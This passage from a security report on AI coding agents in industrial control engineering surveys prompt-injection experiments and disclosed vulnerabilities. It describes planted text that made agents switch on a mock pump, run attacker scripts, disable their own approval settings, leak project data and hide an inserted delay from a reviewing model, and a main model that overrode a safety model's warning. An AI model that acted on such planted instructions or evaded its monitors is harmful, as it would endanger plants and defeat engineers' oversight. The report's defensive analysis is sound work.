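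The WAGO connector, wago-plc-mcp-server, relies on the assistant to ask the user before changing a value. Its developer writes that the assistant does ask, but none of the connector's listed security features holds a write until a person approves it. Those features include an access key, a limit on the number of requests and a tamper-evident log of every write.

### Confirmations a person must give

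A confirmation prompt requires a person only if the agent cannot answer it. When an engineer logs in to a controller that has no program yet, CODESYS opens a prompt to confirm the download, and Beckhoff's *Command Login* describes the same step in TwinCAT. If the program on the controller is out of date, the engineer has to choose how to update it. An agent's tool may reach the same function without opening the dialog, and CODESYS does not document whether its own login-and-download tool opens it.

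With MCP connectors, an approval prompt from the host application can provide the missing step, even if the connector's own confirmation is just a flag. But the user can usually turn these prompts off, as the blogger had done for the SCADA mock-up, and some instructions encourage this. TechIndustryX's *Bring AI coding agents into TwinCAT engineering* says that all AI suggestions require human review before compilation, but its quick-start steps for GitHub Copilot include the command that switches off Copilot's permission requests.

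An agent with terminal access may be able to answer a request meant for the engineer if it can change the host's settings file or click buttons on the screen. Such requests are therefore safest when sent to a device or account that the agent cannot operate.

### Blocks the agent cannot lift

A block stops an action regardless of what the agent puts in the call. The clearest example among the connectors is TcKit's list of blocked controllers, which applies even when the agent sends `confirmed=True`. An engineer could put every production PLC on the list and leave a test controller available.

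The list names the controllers to refuse, so a new PLC is reachable until someone adds it. CODESYS tools, by contrast, can open project files only in folders that the user has approved, and a new installation has no approved folders. A similar list of approved controllers would be safer, because forgetting to add a controller would inconvenience the user but leave the controller protected.

The block is also limited to TcKit. An agent with a terminal on the same workstation might reach the controller through other software or edit the blocked list. TcKit's setup routine already runs in the coding assistant Claude Code and writes TcKit's configuration file. The documentation does not state whether that file contains the blocked list or whether anything prevents the agent from changing it later.

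A restriction on the controller avoids both problems. CODESYS advises engineers to create a separate user on the PLC with only the rights the assistant needs, and to log in as that user. If that account has no right to download, the controller should refuse any download the agent attempts, whichever connector it uses and whatever it has read. But an engineer can easily undo this protection by accident. The agent's tools work through the current login, so if the engineer logs in with a full-rights account for a quick fix and leaves the session open, the agent presumably gets the same rights.

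## Experiments in which planted text redirected an agent

An agent that can download a program or force a value is a security risk if planted text can make it do so. The blogger veganmosfet tested this on mock SCADA systems, and research groups have run much larger tests on coding agents for ordinary software. Planted text redirected most agents from 2025. Some of the newest models resist it much better, but a persistent attacker can still succeed more often than the published averages suggest.

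### Two mock SCADA systems

In a July 2025 demonstration, hidden text in a PDF led Claude Sonnet 4, running in Claude's desktop application, to switch on a mock pump. The visible text was a request for a salary review. Claude wrote an ordinary summary of it and called the write tool, which the user had earlier set to "always accept". veganmosfet found no bug in the connector and blamed the way agents handle untrusted content.

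In November 2025, veganmosfet repeated the attack with a web page and six models. This time the agent was a short program written for the test, with tools for fetching web pages and reading files, and a connection to a mock SCADA system with a few data points. It had no permission checks. With each of the six models, the agent switched on the mock pump after the user asked it to fetch a page containing invisible text.

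The same planted text worked on all four open-weight models, which ranged from Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a laptop, to MiniMax-M2, with 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o needed a different text. GPT-5 took more effort because it refused to write values without explicit permission until the blogger disguised the request.

This happened despite two written warnings. The system instructions were to prefer read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else, and the write tool's description included a warning that the tool directly controlled real industrial equipment. When the blogger later asked GPT-5 why it had not sought permission, it replied that the change was a mistake and that it should never act on such outside instructions. Since the model could state the rule after breaking it, a model's answers to questions about safety are poor evidence of how it will act.

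One person tuned these successful attacks by hand. veganmosfet does not report how many texts failed first or how often the published ones worked, and notes that a reliable text for GPT-5 would take more time. The demonstrations prove that the attack was possible with these models and set-ups, but not how often it works. No agent wrote PLC code in either demonstration, and there was no real controller that might have rejected the command. Both demonstrations tested a direct command to equipment, which is a different route from the one that took a false stop level into the tank's control program.

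### Planted instructions in rules files

The measured rates come from tests on ordinary software. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the injected instruction achieved its stated aim.

Liu and colleagues took five open-source projects, paired each with a rules file from a popular public collection, and planted one of 314 instructions in the file. Each instruction was to run a terminal command that matched an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attacker techniques. Some commands only listed system information, while others searched for passwords or created user accounts. The user's request was to refactor the project (reorganize its code without changing what it does) according to the rules.

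The researchers ran 2,826 tests on the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, trying each combination once, with both editors set to execute commands without user approval. When Cursor chose its own model, the attack succeeded in 67 to 84 percent of tests, depending on the project. The lowest rate in the study was 41 percent, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate depended on the editor as well as the model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it was 69 percent in Cursor and 52 percent in Copilot, a difference too large to be chance with 314 tests in each editor.

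A test counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's intent, even if the command did not finish. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the successes by hand and found that the agent had carried out the planted action in full in about 90 percent of them. Counting only completed actions would therefore lower the highest success rate from 84 to roughly 75 percent.

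In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, Liu and colleagues varied the user's request. The attack worked 15 to 19 times out of 20 with every request, even when the request did not mention the rules file, probably because the agent found and read the file by itself. Careful wording of the task is therefore unlikely to protect an engineer.

To test whether blocking the agent's access to the terminal would stop such attacks, the researchers planted text that asked the agent to write the commands into the project's source code. The agent did so in 277 of 314 tests (88 percent). A developer who later ran the program would have executed the commands without seeing an approval prompt. Altered control logic would take effect in much the same way when an engineer downloaded it to a PLC. However, the planted commands were system calls unrelated to the project, so a reviewer would be more likely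 to notice them than to notice a stop level of 97 instead of 85.

### Web pages and malicious tools

The users in the preceding tests had already stopped using approval prompts. Lee and colleagues examined eight unnamed coding agents and found ways around the prompts in several. With the agents in their default settings, they executed arbitrary commands on the user's computer through five and stole files through four, all without the user's approval. Most of the attacks began with a web page, and one began with a file name in a third-party module.

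One agent kept its approval setting in a file inside the project folder and could edit that file without asking. Text on a web page led it to turn approval off and then run a command. Another agent let the model decide whether each command needed approval, so planted text could control that decision. Planted text might also lead an agent to edit TcKit's list of blocked controllers. Lee and colleagues give no trial counts, so their results, like the SCADA demonstrations, show that these attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

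In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked six products through an attacker-controlled MCP tool, assuming someone had tricked the user into connecting it. The user asked for a maze game. Text in the tool's description led the agent to call the tool, although the game did not require it, and text in the tool's result then led the agent to download and run a script. The attack worked on all 25 pairings of 2025 agents and models, succeeding in 20 to 100 percent of attempts depending on the pairing. In 15 of the pairings, the success rate was at least 80 percent.

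In one of these attacks, on Claude Code, a smaller model correctly flagged the command as unsafe. The main model, whose context contained the planted text, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

| Study | Agents | Location of planted text | Tests | Aim | Success | Permission settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Rules file | 2,826, each combination once | Run a terminal command | 41–84% of tests | Commands ran without approval |
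| Lee and colleagues | Eight unnamed coding agents | Mostly web content | No counts given | Run any command, or steal any file | 5 of 8 agents, and 4 of 8 | Defaults |
| Xie and colleagues, 2025 versions | Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline, Trae | Description and result of an MCP tool | Up to 10 for each of 25 pairings | Download and run a script | 20–100% of attempts | Varied by agent; an attempt counted once the agent called its command tool with the script |

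*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 kinds of attack. The average success rate was 40 percent across 2,000 attack instances and ten models. In one kind of attack, which may well be how an attack on an industrial plant would work, the tool was genuine and the planted text was in the data it retrieved. The average success rate for that attack was 20 percent. It never succeeded against five of the models, but it succeeded 75 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1.

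An attack success rate of zero does not always mean that a model is secure, because a weak model may fail at the attack just as it may fail at ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more vulnerable, because the attacker's task also required competent use of tools. But capable models can also be more resistant. GPT-5 followed text posing as the user in 0.3 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and veganmosfet likewise found larger models harder to redirect. Skill with tools and resistance to planted text are separate properties, so a buyer has to check both.

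### Agents and models of 2026

When revising their paper in 2026, Xie and colleagues repeated the attack on newer releases of five of the agents. They could not buy a new Copilot subscription at the time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in up to ten attempts. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and the other four are newer.

| Agent, 2026 release | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
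|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Windsurf | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Cursor | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Trae | – | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Both the model and the agent software affected how often the attack worked. On Cline, it worked every time with Sonnet 4.5, in both the old and new releases, but never with Sonnet 4.6. On Cursor with Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell from 100 percent in the old release to 20 percent in the new one. Xie and colleagues attribute that drop to a design change. Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only tool names at first, which keeps text in tool descriptions out of the context.

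The researchers call this design the decisive defense and consider better model training insufficient by itself. Their results only partly support that. Cline and Windsurf had no comparable redesign, yet the attack never worked on either of them with the two newer Claude models. But it succeeded every time with Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four agents that offered that model. An engineer choosing an agent therefore can't assume it is safe just because it uses a recent model. Zero successes in ten attempts is also weak evidence of immunity, since an attack that works 26 percent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in 20.

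Anthropic runs larger tests and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41 percent of the time in coding tests, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

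Individual attacks can work often even when the average success rate is low. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) describes ten attempts against Fable 5. The user asked for a summary of a code repository that contained only a simple README file, and the attacker wanted the agent to run untrusted code. In some runs, the agent ran the code without asking. In two it inspected the code carefully and refused, and in four the attack triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers. If those six attempts all failed, the other four succeeded. The blogger judged Fable 5 to be probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which had run the code more reliably.

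Rates of around 40 percent and 0.41 percent can both be accurate. A system card reports an average over many scenarios and attacks, whereas an experienced attacker looks for an attack that works against a particular product and then uses it.

Newer models are also harder to measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI reports a similar increase for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The card also mentions a decline in resistance to jailbreaks, which is a related weakness but not a measurement of prompt injection. OpenAI responded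 to the decline by adjusting what the model refuses.

If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, its measured injection rate will be too low. The rate could also be too high, because a model might be less cautious with a mock-up that looks artificial than with a real plant. Two of veganmosfet's texts from 2025 presented the mock SCADA system as a game or a demonstration, apparently to make the model less cautious.

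### Single attempts, repeated attempts and persistent attackers

VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on average, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of test scenarios. With additional safeguards, the second figure was 57.1 percent. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

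The screen-based figures also show that repeated attempts were far from independent. If every attempt had a separate 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6 percent after eight tries and be practically certain well before the 200th. Instead, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and the attack succeeded early, while others were close to impossible. An attacker gains a lot from the first several tries and much less from later ones, unless they change the attack.

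Attackers change their planted text, so a test with a fixed set of texts tends to understate the risk. Liu and colleagues tested 20 instructions on Cursor and altered only how the rules file presented them. In most versions, the attack worked at least 15 times out of 20. In two versions with less supporting context, it worked once or not at all. Testing only those two would have made Cursor seem almost immune.

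The tool-based attacks show a similar gap. Xie and colleagues adapted a text from AgentDojo, a widely used injection benchmark, and it failed on all 25 of the older pairings. Their own text, tailored to each agent, worked on all 25. Part of the difference comes from placement, because the benchmark text was only in the tool's description, while theirs was also in the tool's result. Jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, provide comparable evidence. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest of the methods that revised their attempts succeeded on 11.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8.

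For the same reason, rates from different system cards do not form a trend. Opus 4.6 scored zero on a coding test in February 2026, and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 percent on the June card's test. The higher rate could equally reflect a weaker model or a stronger attack. Anthropic now also includes outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks. These methods come closer to how a real attacker behaves than a fixed list of attacks does.

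Someone who alters a contractor's document usually can't watch the agent that reads it, so they can't adapt the attack to how the agent responds. But they can rehearse the attack beforehand. Xie and colleagues assumed an attacker with a copy of the same agent, and used their copy to extract its hidden system instructions before they wrote the planted text. Several of the industrial connectors are openly available, so an attacker could practice on their own CODESYS or TwinCAT project. They would lack the plant's files and rules, which makes leaked project data more useful to them.

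### What carries over to control engineering

The results for the agent software apply most directly to industrial control, because control engineers use some of the same products. TiaCommander connects Copilot to Siemens' engineering software, and the TechIndustryX guide tells TwinCAT users how to switch off Copilot's permission requests. An engineer who follows that guide works under much the same conditions as those Liu and colleagues tested. A planted rules file would enter the context in the same way whether the project contained TypeScript or Structured Text. Lee and colleagues' finding about approval settings also applies to any agent that can edit the file storing its own restrictions.

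These percentages do not apply to industrial control systems. They range from 0 to 100 percent depending on the model and the version of the agent, so a figure for one combination is a poor guide to another. An agent asked to refactor a web project or write a maze game also has little reason to run the planted command, whereas one asked to implement a control narrative is supposed to do what the document specifies. The researchers counted terminal commands but did not test whether altered logic would compile for a PLC, pass an engineer's review and survive commissioning, when engineers test a new program on the actual machine. A high rate in these studies could therefore correspond to a much lower rate of harm at a plant.

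The newer results are encouraging for attacks that issue an explicit command. If a user asks for a summary and hidden text tells the agent to start a pump, that instruction is plainly outside the user's task, and developers can train models to ignore such instructions. Some current models would probably resist the 2025 SCADA texts, although none of the 2026 tests described here included a SCADA tool.

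The newer results do not cover a false requirement such as the tank's stop level of 97 percent. The 0.41 percent for Fable 5 is the rate at which the model followed instructions it should have ignored, but the engineer has asked it to follow this requirement.

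## Reported vulnerabilities and the leaking of project data

Security researchers who find a way to attack a coding agent already in use usually inform the vendor and later publish a report. These reports seldom include success rates, but they describe what the attack required, what the attacker gained and often how the vendor responded. All the attacks described here were on agents used for ordinary software, not industrial equipment. Vendors have generally fixed flaws that leak data through one particular channel, but they have done less to stop agents from running harmful code recommended in a project's own files.

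### Harmful code that a project recommends

In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US research organization, published an attack on Claude Code and Codex. The attack begins when a user asks the agent to check an open-source library for security problems. The library's README file recommends a script for this check, and the script starts a program that the attacker supplied. The agent reads the README, judges the script safe and runs it on the user's computer.

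The attack required a mode in which a classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and refers only the rest to the user. This mode is called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. Users had to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2026), but both vendors promote it as safer than letting the agent run everything. The attack required no plug-ins or other special configuration.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the planted files for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same files also worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but ran it anyway. The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times" but give no count. They note that Claude Code had stopped a cruder attack, in which the maintainer of a Java testing library planted an instruction to delete tests and code. The README instead contained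 a plausible suggestion that fit the user's request, which makes it more like the altered tank requirement than the hidden command to start a pump.

The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI of the attack, although it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. The Hacker News reported that no patch was coming, and neither company had responded to ITPro by the time it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

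The AI Now Institute concludes that no change to the models can solve the problem and advises against using AI agents in critical infrastructure. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees about the models but argues that the mistake is to combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as a safeguard. The experiment tested only that combination, so it supports his narrower conclusion better. However, separating these elements would not protect the tank, because the agent in that case only had to write a file. The institute's advice covers that case because it extends to agents whose output informs safety-critical decisions.

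Two weeks earlier, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty program for AI. It describes an attack that begins when a user asks Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The software stops with an error message that names a setup command, and Claude Code runs the command to fix the error. A setup script then fetches the attacker's command from outside the project and executes it, so the project's files contain no malicious payload.

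The attacker gains remote control of the computer with the developer's privileges, including access to any keys and passwords in the environment. Meanwhile, the developer sees two lines of ordinary status messages. The attacker can also replace the fetched command at any time without touching the project. Hall and Engelbrecht do not specify the permission settings or mention any response or fix from Anthropic. They recommend that agents show users everything a command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts download.

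Neither attack depended on text addressed to an AI. A developer who followed the same instructions by hand would have run the same code, although a careful one might have read the script first. On an engineering workstation, an attacker with remote control could do more than steal files. They could open the engineering software and, if the engineer had left a session open, change the controller without further help from the agent.

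NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a third case in April 2026. The attacker controls a library that the project imports. When Codex builds the project, the library creates AGENTS.md, Codex's rules file. In the demonstration, the user asked only for a different greeting. Codex did so but also added a five-minute pause to the code, and a comment that led a second model to omit the pause from its summary for reviewers.

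NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack did not significantly add to the risk of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious dependency can already run its own code.

OpenAI's reasoning holds for the developer's computer but is less convincing for control code. A malicious library might run only in an isolated test environment with no route to the plant, but the program the agent writes there can still reach a controller, because an engineer reviews and downloads it. The library could alter the program directly, but fixed malware could not easily fit a change to code its author had never seen. An agent can adapt the change to the program and then help hide it. In a tank's stop logic, even a delay much shorter than five minutes could cause a spill.

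### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal project files without controlling the workstation. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Simon Willison describes the "lethal trifecta" that makes a leak possible: an agent has access to private data, reads malicious instructions and has a way to send data out. In his example, which involved GitHub's own MCP server, researchers planted text in an issue (a public ticket attached to a software project), and an agent that read the issue disclosed private information about its user.

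*GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in automated build systems, calls these three conditions the precondition for prompt injection attacks. This claim is too broad, because the altered tank requirement needed no way to send data out. Microsoft (2026) recommends that an AI workflow never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. This wider version suits control engineering better, because an agent that reads contractor documents, works through a PLC login and can download programs meets all three of its conditions, even on a computer with no internet connection.

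Project data can leak through web requests, commits and ticket comments, but also through images and links in an agent's answer, which are easy to overlook. If the answer contains an image, the user's browser requests it from a server, and that request can include project data. A link can leak data the same way when the user clicks it.

Researchers have demonstrated leaks through several of these channels. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* and The Next Web's *GitLost* describe attacks on GitHub's assistants. Microsoft found a leak in the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an official vulnerability record, documents another in Claude Code itself.

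| Product | Location of planted text | What could leak | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Chat | Hidden comment in a proposed code change | Private source code, access keys, details of an unpublished vulnerability | Images in the answer | GitHub disabled images by August 14, 2025 |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Public issue or comment | An Anthropic access key, possibly other credentials | Web request, public comment or log | Version 2.1.128, May 5, 2026 |
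| Claude Code | Any content the agent read | Files, environment variables, command output | Requests to a pre-approved website | Version 2.1.163 |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Public issue | A file from a private repository | Public comment | None in code |

In the Copilot Chat case, the attacker needed no access to the private code, because Copilot worked with the permissions of whoever asked it about the proposed change. The attacker only had to wait for someone with access to ask. Legit Security's researcher used this method to extract the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's entire codebase for a cloud access key and leak the result.

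The flaw in Claude Code shows how an attacker can use an agent's permission to read web pages to send data out. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user, even if the user had restricted its tools. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and the site counts downloads. An attacker could therefore lead the agent to request particular files and work out the stolen data from the counts. An engineer who approves a website for an agent, such as a supplier's support forum, needs to know who else can publish there and what they can see.

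*CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the entry for this flaw from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity as 6.0 (medium) under the newest version of the standard scoring system and 9.1 (critical) under an older one. A plant that schedules updates by severity could treat the leak as routine or urgent, depending on which score it uses. MITRE's record also includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation, but CISA made it on the day the record was published.

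Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem with the GitHub Action. The Action could run terminal commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it had removed the secrets. However, the tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox and could still reach them. The planted text also led the agent to alter the stolen key so that GitHub's automatic scanner did not recognize it. An engineer who adds a second connector to an agent can create the same gap in protection.

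GitLost is the only leak in the table without a fix in the product. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the vulnerable workflow in a demonstration by the security company Noma Labs started when someone assigned an issue. It could read a private repository as well as the public one. Noma proposed that GitHub warn users about sharing access keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web reported the case. Until GitHub changes the product, the remedy is for each organization to restrict its workflows' access.

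### What a control project reveals

The leaks above exposed source code and access keys, but a leaked control project can reveal how a plant works and how to damage it. CISA and its partners tell plants to prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams, schematics, descriptions of operating sequences and safety-related information. A project may also contain set points, interlocks and passwords. The tank's project could show an attacker the 85 percent stop level, the controller's network address, and whether a separate switch would stop the pump if the program did not.

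Many attackers lack this knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but knowing which valve positions will destroy a compressor takes expertise. In ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, the part that was supposed to change the process was unfinished. A leaked project could help an attacker identify the valves and the interlocks that would block an attack, though it would not teach them refrigeration or water treatment.

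Attackers already collect this kind of data without prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports on an August 2026 advisory from CISA, the FBI and other agencies. The advisory describes intruders who used AI-written scripts to find and exploit Siemens controllers, then built tools that can read their configuration and ladder logic. The agencies believe the intruders are studying these plants to prepare for later disruption. They could get much of the same information from a leaked project, without connecting to a controller and risking detection.

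How long stolen data stays useful depends on how quickly the owner can change what it describes. A company can replace a leaked password within a day, but it would have to redesign part of the plant to make a leaked interlock diagram obsolete. Control equipment stays in service so long that a diagram stolen this year could still be accurate in the late 2030s. A plant that learns of a leak should therefore change its passwords and network access first, and assume that the attacker will still know the rest.

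### Data sent to the model provider

Project data also leaves the plant without an attack. An agent that uses a hosted model normally sends the provider its context at every step, including the contents of the files it has opened. Employees may also send project data by hand. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes well-meaning staff who experiment with public tools such as ChatGPT to improve a control system. In these cases the user or employer, rather than an attacker, chooses which company receives the data, although the employer may not know about the choice.

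For data sent to a vendor in ordinary use, CISA advises operators to agree with the vendor on a policy that covers storage, encryption and where the data may go. It also warns that foreign governments can compel companies based in their countries to act against a customer's interests. A model trained on sensor readings may also retain some of that information for a long time. The agencies' simplest advice is not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that outside parties host.

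Sending project data to a model provider and leaking it through prompt injection are separate risks, and a plant that has addressed only one remains exposed to the other. A good contract with the provider does not stop an injected leak, because it does not bind the attacker. A local model keeps files from going to a provider, but an agent that runs on one can still leak them if it can fetch web pages or post to a ticket system.

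Network rules can help with both. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that plants following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards should face little risk from AI embedded in their equipment. Under those standards, equipment communicates only along paths the plant has explicitly approved. The argument works well for a device that doesn't need to contact anything outside its zone. But an engineering agent with a hosted model needs an approved path to the provider, and the Claude Code flaw shows that an approved path can carry stolen data.

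A code-generating agent that uses a hosted model normally sends data to the model's provider, so that traffic alone is not evidence of a leak. Investigators of a suspected leak would learn more from logs of the agent's tool calls, which would show the other sites it contacted and the comments, commits and messages it sent.

### Incidents at industrial sites

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed prompt injection incident at an industrial site. In the closest cases, attackers used AI as a tool. The intruders in the August advisory used it to write scripts, and the plants they attacked need not have used any AI. Help Net Security's article draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026, most of which involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware.

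People have already tried prompt injection on ordinary software outside the laboratory. Microsoft found planted instructions in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one repository, text disguised as a feature request led an agent to prepare a change that would have added malicious code to a documentation website. Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing on a copy of a well-known project. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, describes a flaw in a live workflow that sorted issues for the coding tool Cline. From December 21, 2025 to February 9, 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited it to compromise the tool's releases. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that researchers found similar flaws in repositories belonging to all three companies, which have since released mitigations.

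Researchers could find much of this because the repositories are public. Control narratives and PLC projects are usually private, so outsiders cannot search them for planted text. Agents are also new to control engineering, and the Siemens and CODESYS tools date only from April 2026. With few targets in use, a lack of incidents would be unsurprising even if the attack worked well, so it would be little guide to what will happen once these tools are common.

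If an attack succeeded, the plant might mistake it for an ordinary error. A robust audit trail of AI decisions could show which it was, but CISA and its partners acknowledge that such a trail may be difficult to produce. Even a plant that identified the cause might choose not to publish it.

Sabotage of engineering software can stay hidden for years. According to Help Net Security, researchers at SentinelLabs recently uncovered fast16, a program whose main components date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations without touching any machinery. Engineers who used the results saw no sign of a problem. The method is similar to an attack on a coding agent because both corrupt engineers' work before it reaches any equipment, although fast16 did not involve a language model.

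A simple calculation shows how much the lack of reports can reveal. Let d be the probability that someone recognizes an incident as prompt injection and publishes it, and k the number of incidents. If the incidents are independent, the probability that no report appears is

(1 − d)^k

If ten incidents had occurred and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 60 percent chance of hearing about none of them. If each had a 50 percent chance, that probability would fall to about 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but the two cases correspond roughly to different attacks. A pump that starts while an agent summarizes a document would probably prompt an investigation, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence that this has not happened often. It is much weaker evidence about altered limits in control programs, which may have no visible effect for years.

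## Whether tests and reviews catch altered control code

An engineer's last chance to catch the tank's altered stop level, 97 percent instead of 85, is before the code is downloaded to the controller. Researchers have measured how well compilers, simulators, model checkers and human reviewers find faults in programs. In the control-code studies, most of the faults were ordinary mistakes by language models, and nearly all the programs ran in software, not on industrial equipment. An attacker can choose a fault that the checks are likely to miss, so these results don't measure how often the checks would catch an attack.

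### Compilation and structural rules

A compiler checks that a program follows the grammar of its language, that every name refers to something and that the data types fit together. It does not check whether the program does what it is meant to do. Chen and colleagues had eight models write programs for 301 Structured Text tasks, using four generation methods. Of the 9,632 results, 84 percent compiled but only 72 percent behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. In a smaller set of 157 faulty programs, the most common causes were mistakes in updating outputs (27 percent) and in arithmetic or boundary conditions (22 percent).

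Structural rules also examine a program's text without running it, but they can include knowledge that a compiler lacks. A rule might require a program to contain a particular constant or to set every output it declares. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) tested a rule that forbids using one manufacturer's software library to communicate with another manufacturer's controller. They tested it on Python scripts, not PLC programs. The scripts came from an earlier study in which language models generated attacks on controllers, but the library mismatch is an ordinary error.

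Of the 833 scripts intended for a single manufacturer's equipment, 118 (14.2 percent) used an unsuitable communication library. A looser count of all 883 scripts found 180 (20.4 percent). The libraries were real, so in a smaller sample a check for nonexistent packages and functions missed 28 of 29 flagged scripts. The rate is uncertain because Rashid and colleagues took the intended manufacturer from file names. Where the code also named a manufacturer, using that name instead of the file name halved the rate.

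A rule requiring the tank's program to contain a stop level of 85 would reject the altered version, unless whoever wrote the rule took the number from the altered file.

### Simulation over scan cycles

A simulation feeds a program chosen inputs, scan by scan, and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program behaved as expected in those scans. Chen and colleagues found that checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, missed 34 of the 157 faulty programs. Checking every second scan still missed 11. The choice of inputs also matters. Half the tasks in their benchmark run for 15 scans or fewer, so a fault that appears only in a rare plant state could easily pass.

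Agents often write these tests themselves. *STMutants* (Kabir, Islam and Lou, 2026) measured how sensitive such tests are by making 108 small changes to 11 correct Structured Text programs. Tests written by GPT-5.2 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught 93 of the changes. Of the 41 changes that replaced a constant, such as a threshold or a time, GPT-5.2's tests caught 34 and Claude's caught 35. Both sets of tests did much worse on a sequencer in which a fault shows only after several scans. GPT-5.2's tests missed five of the ten changes to that program, and Claude's missed nine.

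In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, models wrote tests from the requirement without seeing any program. The correct program passed every test in only 75 of 138 usable sets. The sets it passed caught a small change to the program in 99 of 135 cases.

In both studies, the models that wrote the tests were given accurate information, either the correct program or the correct requirement. The results therefore show how well the tests detect departures from that information, but not how well they work when the information itself is false.

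### Model checking

A model checker builds a mathematical model of the program and tries to prove that a stated property holds in every state the model can reach, not just for chosen inputs. In one method, k-induction, the checker shows that the property holds for the first k scans, and then that whenever it holds for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next. Together these steps cover every scan, however long the controller runs. If the property can fail, the checker tries to find a sequence of inputs that breaks it.

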